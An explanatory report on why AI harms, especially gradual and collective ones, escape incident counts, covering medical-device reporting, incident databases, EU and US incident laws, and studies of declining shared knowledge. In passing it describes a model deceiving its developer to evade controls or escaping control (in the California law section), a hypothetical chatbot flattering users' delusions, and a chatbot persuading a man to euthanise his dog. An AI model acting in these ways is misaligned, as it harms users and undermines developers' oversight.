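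Adverse-event forms ask for a death, an injury or a malfunction, and a gradual decline in a program's accuracy is none of these. Imagine a program for reading chest scans that misses 10 of every 100 cancers, then misses 14 after the hospital begins to treat older patients. The extra four patients have suffered serious harm, but their cases look the same as the ten that the program would have missed anyway. A doctor who reported one of them would be reporting a missed cancer, which even a good program sometimes produces. Some faults don't cause a missed diagnosis at all, because doctors who find a program useless may just ignore it, and nobody files a report about that.

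### What recalls add

A recall, in which a manufacturer corrects or removes a faulty product, does not depend on an outside report. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The researchers searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries, which are supposed to give early warning, and found nothing on 22 of the 43, though they searched by device name and may have missed some reports.

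Problems with how people used a device were among those most strongly associated with recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such a problem on record. Recalls were also more common among devices without a clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%). But the link with clinical evidence was weak after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, and with only 43 recalls the uncertainty is wide. They recommend combining the separate databases into one system.

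Babic and colleagues want larger changes. Manufacturers would tell the FDA every three months if they had substantially changed a program's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it. They would check whether similar patients get similar results and report performance separately for different groups of patients. An independent investigator would examine deaths and serious injuries before a report was filed. Babic and colleagues also support labels like those on food, so hospitals could see what kinds of patients the manufacturer had tested the program on.

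The quarterly reports are the most useful of these proposals for diffuse harm, because they would measure the program's performance instead of relying on complaints. But a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about. Measuring performance also requires finding out which patients really had the disease, which may take years for a slow-growing cancer. And the rules would cover only medical devices, so they would not have applied to the ChatGPT advice that preceded the bromide poisoning.

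### When counting injuries works

Counting cases works well when an injury is so unusual that a few stand out. In 1971, doctors in Boston linked the hormone DES to a rare vaginal cancer after studying eight young patients and finding that the mothers of seven had taken it. Cutroneo and colleagues include similar examples among the reactions that reporting systems catch best, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction that drugs often cause.

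Common injuries can also be counted reliably if someone records all of them, along with how much people used the product and how many injuries would have happened without it. Driverless cars come close to meeting these conditions. A crash happens at a particular time and place, and US regulators require companies to report crashes whether or not the software was to blame. The cars log every mile, and human drivers on the same streets provide a baseline.

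Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its cars' crash record over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 with that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. That figure is based on a handful of crashes, and the company has driven many more miles since. The human baseline is also imperfect because police never hear about many minor crashes, so comparisons of serious crashes are more reliable.

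Deaths take longer to compare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed no more often than American drivers, whose rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Because researchers can know how many miles a fleet has driven, they can at least work out how many more it needs to drive. They can't do the equivalent with drug reports, which don't show how many people took the drug.

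Crash rates leave out harm that involves no crash. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews. If a driverless car delays a fire engine by two minutes and a house burns down as a result, the fire will not appear in the company's crash record.

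## What do AI incident databases and incident laws record?

An AI incident database may include harm that a crash record leaves out, such as a driverless car delaying a fire engine. These databases accept almost any harm that AI contributed to, including harm to society. Some governments also now require AI companies to report certain incidents. Definitions of an incident vary widely, and the databases with the broadest definitions are ones that no company has to report to.

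### How the databases find incidents

The AI Incident Database, which lists the bromide poisoning, was partly inspired by a public catalogue that numbers software security flaws so that everyone can refer to the same one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The harm need only be alleged because the editors work from news stories, lawsuits and other public documents.

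By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents drawn from over 3,000 reports, and its incident numbers passed 1,000 in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical survey, counted 233 new incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about the same period, from 100 million to 300 million. Many of the incidents don't involve ChatGPT, but the comparison shows that a rising count is weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

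The OECD's automated monitor has thousands of entries, and the OECD also has the broadest definition of an incident. It covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, the environment or "communities". If harm is possible but has not happened, the OECD calls the event a hazard.

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), defines an incident more narrowly, as a "sudden" event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This excludes harm that builds up slowly or never becomes public.

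### Why the counts follow attention

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, all involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Two researchers read each report and recorded who suffered, what the harm was and what had gone wrong.

Malicious use was a factor in 198 of the incidents, many of them deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Invented facts were a factor in only 56. People ask chatbots questions constantly, so wrong answers must vastly outnumber deepfakes of politicians, but they seldom make the news. Only three incidents involved the energy, equipment and labour that AI uses. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues expect the press to over-report sensational subjects such as impersonation and to under-report rule-breaking use of AI by students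 and employees, who have good reason to hide it.

How researchers select and classify reports can also affect the findings. In this sample, most of the harm fell on people who had not used the AI system, whereas an earlier analysis of 639 reports, covering AI of all kinds, found that most incidents harmed the user. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues attribute the difference to differences between generative AI and older systems. That is plausible, because a deepfake usually targets someone other than its maker. But the earlier team used a language model to classify its reports, while the later team did so by hand, which may explain part of the difference.

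### What the editors find hard to record

Paeth and colleagues describe several kinds of harm that strain the AI Incident Database.

Some harms have no clear start or end date. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, the editors could not tell when the faulty part came into use or when the harm to the families ended. They also had to choose between one entry for the whole affair and one for each family. Disinformation campaigns pose the same problem because they can run for years across several countries.

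Other harms recur many times. If people asked a chatbot for 100 million answers a day and one in 10,000 contained an invented reference, there would be 10,000 new incidents every day, nearly all alike. The database classes such repeats as *variants*, which are incidents with the same cause, a similar harm and the same AI system as a known one. This saves the editors a lot of work, but when every repeat is filed under one heading, readers can't tell whether the failure happened twice or 2 million times.

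The editors include incidents whose harm appears only in the aggregate and is "potentially unobservable at the individual level", but they find these the hardest to analyse and compare with others. They give the example of an allegation that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud most heavily to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate could be serious.

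They also doubt that better reporting would remove all the uncertainty, because sometimes nobody can find out what would have happened without the AI system. Companies know more than journalists do but may not have kept the necessary logs.

### Tangible and intangible harm

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a scheme for classifying the database's entries. It distinguishes *tangible harm*, which is an observable injury, loss or damage, from *intangible harm*, which usually can't be observed directly. Whether something counts as intangible harm often depends on a society's norms. By 2024 the scheme covered 214 incidents.

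This at least gives diffuse harm a place in the records, but Paeth and colleagues report two problems. It is often impossible to tell whether an intangible harm occurred or only might have occurred. The people doing the classifying also disagree, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differ. Clearer definitions reduced the disagreement but did not end it.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues deliberately left out gradual harm. They note that both of their sources define an incident as a single event, so damage that accumulates over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking, is unlikely to appear. Some incidents may be early signs of such damage. For example, a company that trains on copyrighted pictures today might leave artists poorer in ten years. The researchers recorded the copyright problem but did not speculate about the artists' future, because the technology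 is changing quickly.

That is a reasonable rule, but they were more lenient with single events. When a report did not establish whether anyone had come to harm, they assumed the worst case. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a man to have his dog put down, and they classified the incident as though the decision had been wrong. The data therefore include unverified harms from single events but not unverified gradual harms.

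Gradual harm can still enter the data when it forces somebody to act. The researchers had to create a category for magazines that closed submissions after receiving too many poor AI-written pieces. Editors had presumably been losing time for months, but the closures were events that journalists could report. The list would not have included a magazine that quietly hired another reader to handle the extra work.

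### The European Union's definition

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. The EU's rules, in its AI Act, set separate duties for particular uses of AI and for the most powerful models.

Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software for sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and keeping critical infrastructure safe. The provider must tell national authorities about any *serious incident*, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

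- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change its definition of a serious incident, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy. The definition closely resembles the OECD's, but it omits harm to communities and does not mention a series of events. The Act's first article lists protecting democracy and the rule of law among its aims, yet damage to either is reportable only if it also produces one of the four results in the definition.

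The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives the word "indirectly" a narrower meaning than one that would include slow harm. In one example, a program misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a credit scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a lender refuses a loan. In both, a human decision comes between the software and the harm, but the harm still falls on a single patient or borrower.

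Under the draft's test for causation, an incident caused a harm if the harm would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. The draft uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" for this test, and the choice matters a great deal for statistical harm. On the stricter reading, the company in the worked example with a relative risk of 1.3 would have no individual illness to report, even though its chatbot had made 30,000 people ill.

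The provision on fundamental rights goes further. The Commission wants reports only of breaches that interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes applicants because of their ethnicity. This covers what Smuha calls collective harm, since the reportable incident is a pattern rather than a single case. But the provider must still have breached a legal obligation, and European law has many obligations about discrimination and few, if any, about the reliability of scientific papers.

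The Commission's examples of a malfunction include "significant drops in accuracy", which would cover a program for reading chest scans that begins to miss more cancers. For AI in medical devices, however, the Act limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Other health incidents remain under the device rules, which have the weaknesses already described.

### Widespread infringement

A second term in the AI Act, *widespread infringement*, sounds much closer to societal harm. It means an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their "collective interests" in several member states. The European Commission gives public health, environmental protection and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples. Society holds these interests in common, and likely harm is enough, so the definition does not seem to require a victim.

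The Commission's draft would largely remove this possibility, because it makes a widespread infringement reportable only if it is also a serious incident. The term therefore adds no reportable harms and only shortens the reporting deadline, from 15 days after the provider learns of the incident to two.

As of early December 2026, the European Commission's guidance on serious AI incidents still appears to be a draft. The Commission published it in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidance among the documents that the Commission planned to develop during 2026.

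The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for the main list of sensitive uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The reporting duty in Article 73 is not postponed, but Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the rules determining which systems are high-risk are, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

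### The most powerful models

A chatbot that helps someone write a medical paper is not on the high-risk list. It may instead fall under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 to companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Its deadlines run from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies may report several similar incidents together, which helps with repeated failures. But the code covers almost the same kinds of harm as Article 73, adding only serious cybersecurity breaches.

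The Act's preamble covers a wider range of possible harms from these models. The systemic risks it lists, which companies have to assess in advance, include negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content. If such harm developed gradually, though, a company might have no serious incident to report.

The AI Office has begun to receive information under these rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the office about the attack on Hugging Face in July, but they warn that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That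 question is about a trend, so the Commission can look beyond incidents when it wants to.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models that take an exceptional amount of computing power to train to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

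Much of the law depends on its definition of *catastrophic risk*. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

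Critical safety incidents include harm from such a catastrophe, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury. A developer must also report one kind of incident that involves no injury, in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

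New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and the amended text adopts California's definition, including its 50-person threshold and single-incident requirement. The main difference from California's law is the reporting deadline, which will be 72 hours for developers in New York. The law takes effect in January 2027.

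The two halves of California's definition exclude different forms of diffuse harm. The harm threshold excludes damage to a shared good, because the medical literature can become less reliable without anyone dying or losing property. Statistical harm could easily meet that threshold, since the 30,000 extra illnesses in the worked example are 600 times the minimum and the law does not require anyone to name the victims. But the single-incident requirement excludes those illnesses, because they did not arise from one incident. It also excludes small harms to many people, even if 100 million people each lost $11, for a total of $1.1 billion.

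Suppose a company released a version of its chatbot that agreed too readily with delusions, and 60 users became seriously ill over the next month. The case would probably not qualify, because flattering a user is not on the list of things that the model must have done. The 60 illnesses do exceed the threshold, and one could argue that the update is a single incident because it has a date.

The legislators had sensible reasons for this limit. They wanted to prevent disasters, and a 15-day deadline needs a start date. A company cannot say on which day public knowledge began to decline. The Commission's draft similarly defends a narrow reading of the rights provision because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action. But a year without a critical safety incident is not necessarily a year without serious harm.

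### Testing one slow harm

The table applies each definition to the false references in PubMed Central, on the assumption that AI caused most of them.

| Definition | Does it cover the false references? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably | Editors accept harm to society |
| AIAAIC | Doubtful | The harm was not sudden |
| OECD incident | Yes, read broadly | It allows a series of events and harm to communities |
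| CSET tangible harm | Probably not | Nobody has observed an injury, loss or damage |
| CSET intangible harm | Possibly | It depends on the annotator |
| EU serious incident | No | None of the four results has demonstrably occurred |
| EU widespread infringement | No | On the draft guidance, it must also be a serious incident |
| California and New York | No | There were no deaths, property losses or single incident |

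No legally binding definition covers the false references, though some voluntary ones do. This is partly unavoidable, because a company that faces penalties for not reporting needs to know exactly what to report. A voluntary database can use a vaguer definition, but it depends on what companies and others choose to make public, and the companies hold the best evidence of gradual harm.

### Are these systems meant to produce totals?

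The people who run incident databases could fairly say that nobody should expect a total from them. Paeth and colleagues say the AI Incident Database exists to make incidents less likely to recur. The European Commission wants an early warning system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, recommends adverse-event reporting so that regulators can monitor AI after its release and act on what they find.

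For this purpose, one good report may be enough. After reading about the man with bromism, an AI company can test whether its current models still suggest bromide in place of salt, and correct them if they do, without knowing how many other people followed the same advice. Aviation and cybersecurity have learned a great deal from incomplete records, and Paeth and colleagues point out that both fields collect them despite the uncertainty.

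The defence holds for events like the bromide poisoning, but people do use the entries as totals. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues count how often each harm occurs in their 499 incidents because they think prevalence should help decide which risks to address first. They warn that the data are probably unrepresentative. A policymaker who sees only the ranking will conclude that deepfakes deserve far more attention than wrong answers, which may or may not be true.

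Gradual harm also limits what anyone can learn from these systems. Nobody can investigate an incident that never reached the database, and even recorded incidents don't show whether a remedy worked. If every chatbot maker added a look-up feature next year and the number of invented references halved, the database might not reflect it, because journalists might write just as many stories about the ones that remained. Airlines, by contrast, can check their progress because they know how many flights they run and investigators examine every serious accident.

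A database could capture gradual harm better by recording studies as well as events. The OECD's monitor already does this by accident, because its two entries on false references each lead to a study that measured a rate. But someone has to measure the harm first, and the monitor had nothing to record until the Columbia team finished its audit.

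## Is AI degrading shared knowledge?

Several research teams have measured the number of questions on a programmers' forum, visits to Wikipedia and the range of topics in scientific papers, much as the Columbia team measured references. Most found a change, but not every change is a loss or is caused by AI. An economic model from February 2026 has drawn the most attention, because it explains how public knowledge could shrink even if AI gives everyone good advice.

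### How good advice could shrink public knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge, both needed for a good decision. *General knowledge* is useful to everybody, such as how shares differ from bonds. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one person's situation, such as how much risk a particular investor can bear.

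People usually gain knowledge that helps them and knowledge that could help others through the same work. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system, and if she posts the solution on a public forum, she also helps others who run into the same bug later. That help is a positive externality. She does the work to fix her own system, so she has little reason to consider the benefit to others when she decides how much effort to make.

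Suppose an AI agent fixes a bug for a programmer. She is better off, because her system works and she has saved an afternoon, but nobody posts the solution online. One missing post hardly matters, but if millions of people do the same, they stop adding to general knowledge, while existing knowledge becomes less useful as the world changes.

In the model, *X* measures how accurately a community knows the things that matter to everyone. People's learning adds an amount *L* in each period, and *D* measures how quickly the world changes. The stock in the next period is:

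next *X* = 1 / [1 / (*X* + *L*) + *D*]

Suppose *X* is 4, *L* is 1 and *D* is 0.05, in arbitrary units. The next *X* is 1 / (0.2 + 0.05), which is 4 again, so learning exactly makes up for the knowledge that goes out of date. If AI halves *L* to 0.5, the stock drops to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles at about 2.9.

In the full model it would fall further, because *L* depends on *X*. An investor, for example, gains little from working out her attitude to risk if she doesn't know what a bond is. When the stock of general knowledge shrinks, people have less reason to learn about their own situation, so they learn less and the stock shrinks again. *L* also depends on how well forums, professional networks and search engines pool what people learn. The stock always grows when pooling improves and shrinks when AI gives more accurate personal advice.

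### When the stock collapses

Whether the stock of shared knowledge shrinks or disappears depends on the *elasticity of effort*, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its payoff falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% drop in the payoff makes people learn about a third less.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run |
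|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Survives, but is smaller the more accurate the advice |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Survives if it starts above a critical level, otherwise disappears |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Disappears, however large it was at the start |

The number comes from the case where the stock, *X*, is already small. The learning needed to maintain the stock is then proportional to *X*², and the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If *X* halves, the learning needed falls to a quarter. At an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough for the stock to recover. At an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

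In this model, moderately accurate advice still makes people better off in the long run, because the improvement in their decisions outweighs the loss of general knowledge. Past a certain accuracy, more accurate advice makes them worse off, even when the elasticity is below 4. The advice becomes useless because people no longer have the general knowledge they need to apply it, even though its accuracy never falls.

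If people write fewer explanations for others because they can ask AI instead, that would harm a shared good, and no injury count would include it. Every user would have received the help they asked for. The people who lose would be later learners, who would never know which explanations were missing.

Other theorists have reached similar results through different mechanisms. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), people adopt AI because it makes them more productive, but their AI-generated work enters the training data for later models and makes those models worse. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare AI systems that pool people's beliefs and feed them back. They find that replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate about at least one subject.

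### What critics dispute

None of these models measures anything, and Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this their central criticism in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. Nobody has estimated the elasticity on which collapse depends, and they expect it to vary a great deal. Doctors and engineers have to keep learning to get and keep a licence, while someone who looks up a spreadsheet formula may be happy never to learn it.

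An elasticity above 4 would be high. Studies of individual workers usually find that hours worked respond to pay with an elasticity below 1. Learning may be easier to give up than paid work, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that complete collapse would be unusual. The gradual decline in the first row of the table doesn't require such a high elasticity, and the model gives no estimate of how large that decline would be.

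Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI produces general knowledge. The AI system AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the shapes of a great many proteins, and anyone can use the results. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In one extension of their model, AI adds a fixed amount to the common stock of knowledge in every period. The stock can then never reach zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. If AI's contribution grew quickly enough as the advice improved, the stock could increase. This seems most likely in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check whether a new result is correct.

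In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins points out that everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Real communities include experienced people whose main purpose is to preserve and pass on what they know, as grandmothers do in many societies, and AI doesn't remove their reason to teach. Robbins notes that adding such people to the model would have the same mathematical effect as the AI contributions in the extension, so they would prevent a complete collapse but not a decline. A generation that learned less would also eventually supply fewer of these experts.

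Another assumption is that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. That may be true of a doctor who can describe a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease, though it is less true of the patient, who can take the right pill without knowing how it works.

Acemoglu and colleagues hold the accuracy of AI advice constant in their model, so critics can't refute it by showing that chatbots keep improving. Kallel and El Louadi regard a decline in the quality of AI's own recommendations as the model's most distinctive prediction and suggest looking for it, but that prediction comes from their own simplified version. Better evidence against the original model would be that people who save time by using AI spend it on other work that they share publicly.

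Kallel and El Louadi also cite earlier false alarms, such as Socrates' warning that writing would make people forgetful. They concede that the precedent is imperfect, because writing stores a person's reasoning while an AI agent can replace it.

The paper's proposed remedy is its least persuasive part. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center, which issued the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that imposed the cap alone would put its own firms at a disadvantage. In the paper's model, better pooling of human knowledge raises welfare without either problem.

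### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Evidence from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, comes closest to testing the first step in the model. Kallel and El Louadi cite del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), who found that activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They measured this drop relative to similar forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. A general loss of interest in forums would have affected those sites too, so AI is the most likely cause of the drop.

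The decline has continued since. The site received about 200,000 new questions a month at its height in 2014, and fewer than 4,000 by December 2025. AI can't explain all of this, because the number of questions had been drifting down for years before ChatGPT, many common questions already had an answer, and beginners complained that moderators closed their questions too readily. Researchers also can't simply extend the original comparison. Russian and Chinese programmers now have capable chatbots of their own, and AI has become very good at mathematics, so the comparison forums no longer show what would have happened without it.

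The site seems to have lost useful questions as well as trivial repeats of old ones, whose loss would do the public little harm. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut their posts about as much as beginners did, and that users' ratings of the remaining posts did not change significantly.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. That would still be a loss to the public, since other programmers can't read them. The AI company can read the chats, and researchers who study conversation logs might find out how much has moved. An injury count would miss this harm to a shared good, because each programmer who asked a chatbot probably got an answer sooner.

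The evidence on Wikipedia is less clear. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views over recent months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. He attributed the fall to search engines that answer questions directly, often with AI, and to younger people looking for information on social media. But even the number of human readers is uncertain. The foundation had only just improved its bot detection, after discovering that some of the traffic it had counted as human in May and June 2025 came from bots built to look human.

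Comparing subjects within Wikipedia helps to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that people read and wrote less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an encyclopedia. A general shift to social media would probably not produce that pattern. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, fitted a model of how online archives grow to Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT, and found more additions by AI and fewer by people. Their result depends on the equations they chose, so it is weaker evidence than a direct count of human and AI additions would be.

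A reader who gets a correct answer from a search page instead of Wikipedia loses nothing. But Wikipedia recruits its volunteers and donors from its readers, so if fewer people visit, fewer may correct and update the articles, which both the remaining readers and AI companies use. This would also harm a shared good, but the harm would take years to show and would have no specific date for an incident database to record.

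### More papers, fewer topics

The best-known evidence that AI can help individuals while harming the group concerns science. Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, papers that used AI methods. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

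Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field and measured the distance from the group's centre to its farthest paper. They did the same with 1,000 non-AI papers and repeated the process 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields. The most likely reason is that scientists use AI where data are plentiful.

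Hao and colleagues also looked at whether papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. If ten papers cite one original, they form 45 pairs, and if one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, the score is 20%. The score was 22% lower for originals that used AI. They describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on the same popular problem without building on one another.

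These figures show that AI papers are concentrated on fewer topics, but not that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without them. Any sample of papers that share a method, such as electron microscopy, is likely to cover fewer topics than a sample that doesn't. The overall effect depends on whether scientists wrote the AI papers instead of more varied ones or in addition to them. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so the effect on the whole literature must so far be small.

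The individual gains are uncertain too. Ambitious scientists may adopt new methods sooner, which could explain some of the gap between those who use AI and those who don't. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared people at similar early stages of their careers, but they say they can't fully establish cause. Most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, and the evidence from the chatbot era is preliminary.

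If science is narrowing, that harms a shared good, but it is hard even to imagine an injured party. The scientists who use AI gain from it, and nobody is in a position to complain about the questions that go unstudied.

Research on AlphaFold points in the opposite direction. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied what happened after biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures in July 2021. Basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure rose by 15% to 40%, relative to proteins that already had one, as researchers moved into neglected areas where AI had supplied the missing data. They kept determining structures by experiment at nearly the same rate. Hill and Stein found no sign yet of a similar rise in early drug development.

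The scientific literature as a whole shows little narrowing that began with chatbots. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers among 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Physics and mathematics papers were as varied in 2025 as in 2015. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before 2022, as the field converged on subjects such as deep learning.

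Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard wording about licences, data and authors' roles, which journals increasingly require. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the apparent increase in similarity disappeared. Without that step, an analyst could easily have blamed AI for a change in journal requirements. However, the study's measure may miss a modest increase in similarity, because two papers chosen at random have almost nothing in common.

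### False references and polished prose

Software errors can also inflate counts of false references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in survey papers about AI were fabricated. That figure resulted from an error in how the software extracted and classified citations. The corrected version, based on the source files of 50 surveys, reports about 0.14%, with most of the false references in a few papers.

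The Columbia team's audit implies a much lower rate, about one reference in 24,000 for the whole period it covered. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference is far larger, because each paper has many references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts that share at one in 458 for 2025.

The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, says the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, when AI writing tools were coming into general use. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that Zhao and colleagues also found a rise after mid-2024, using a different method.

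Experts also cite invented works. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one reference to a work that does not exist, and half of those were at the most recent conference. The researchers who wrote these papers study language models and presumably know that the models invent references.

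AI has also changed how scientists write. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that the writing shifted sharply in 2024 towards harder words and simpler sentences. The shift was greater among researchers working in countries where English is not the native language, and AI probably helps them publish. Lin and colleagues worry that AI also makes science harder for the public to read.

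Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 common words and found that 796 had surged since 2022, 199 had declined, and 71 had risen and then dropped. "Delve" was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. They call the affected vocabulary negligible because the papers they studied contain tens of millions of distinct words, but most of those must be very rare, and the affected words are about 7% of the common words tested. Still, the trend in the variety of words within a typical paper did not change in any of the five disciplines, so the evidence that AI is making scientific prose uniform is weak.

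Readers have long treated careful writing as a rough sign of careful research. AI may be making that sign less reliable, a subtler change but possibly a more important one. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review), using software to detect signs of AI in the abstracts. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without such signs, but a worse chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

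Scientists who started using AI also posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive. Editors and reviewers therefore have more to read and a less reliable way of deciding what deserves their attention. The detection software makes mistakes, and the data end in June 2024, so both effects could be larger or smaller now.

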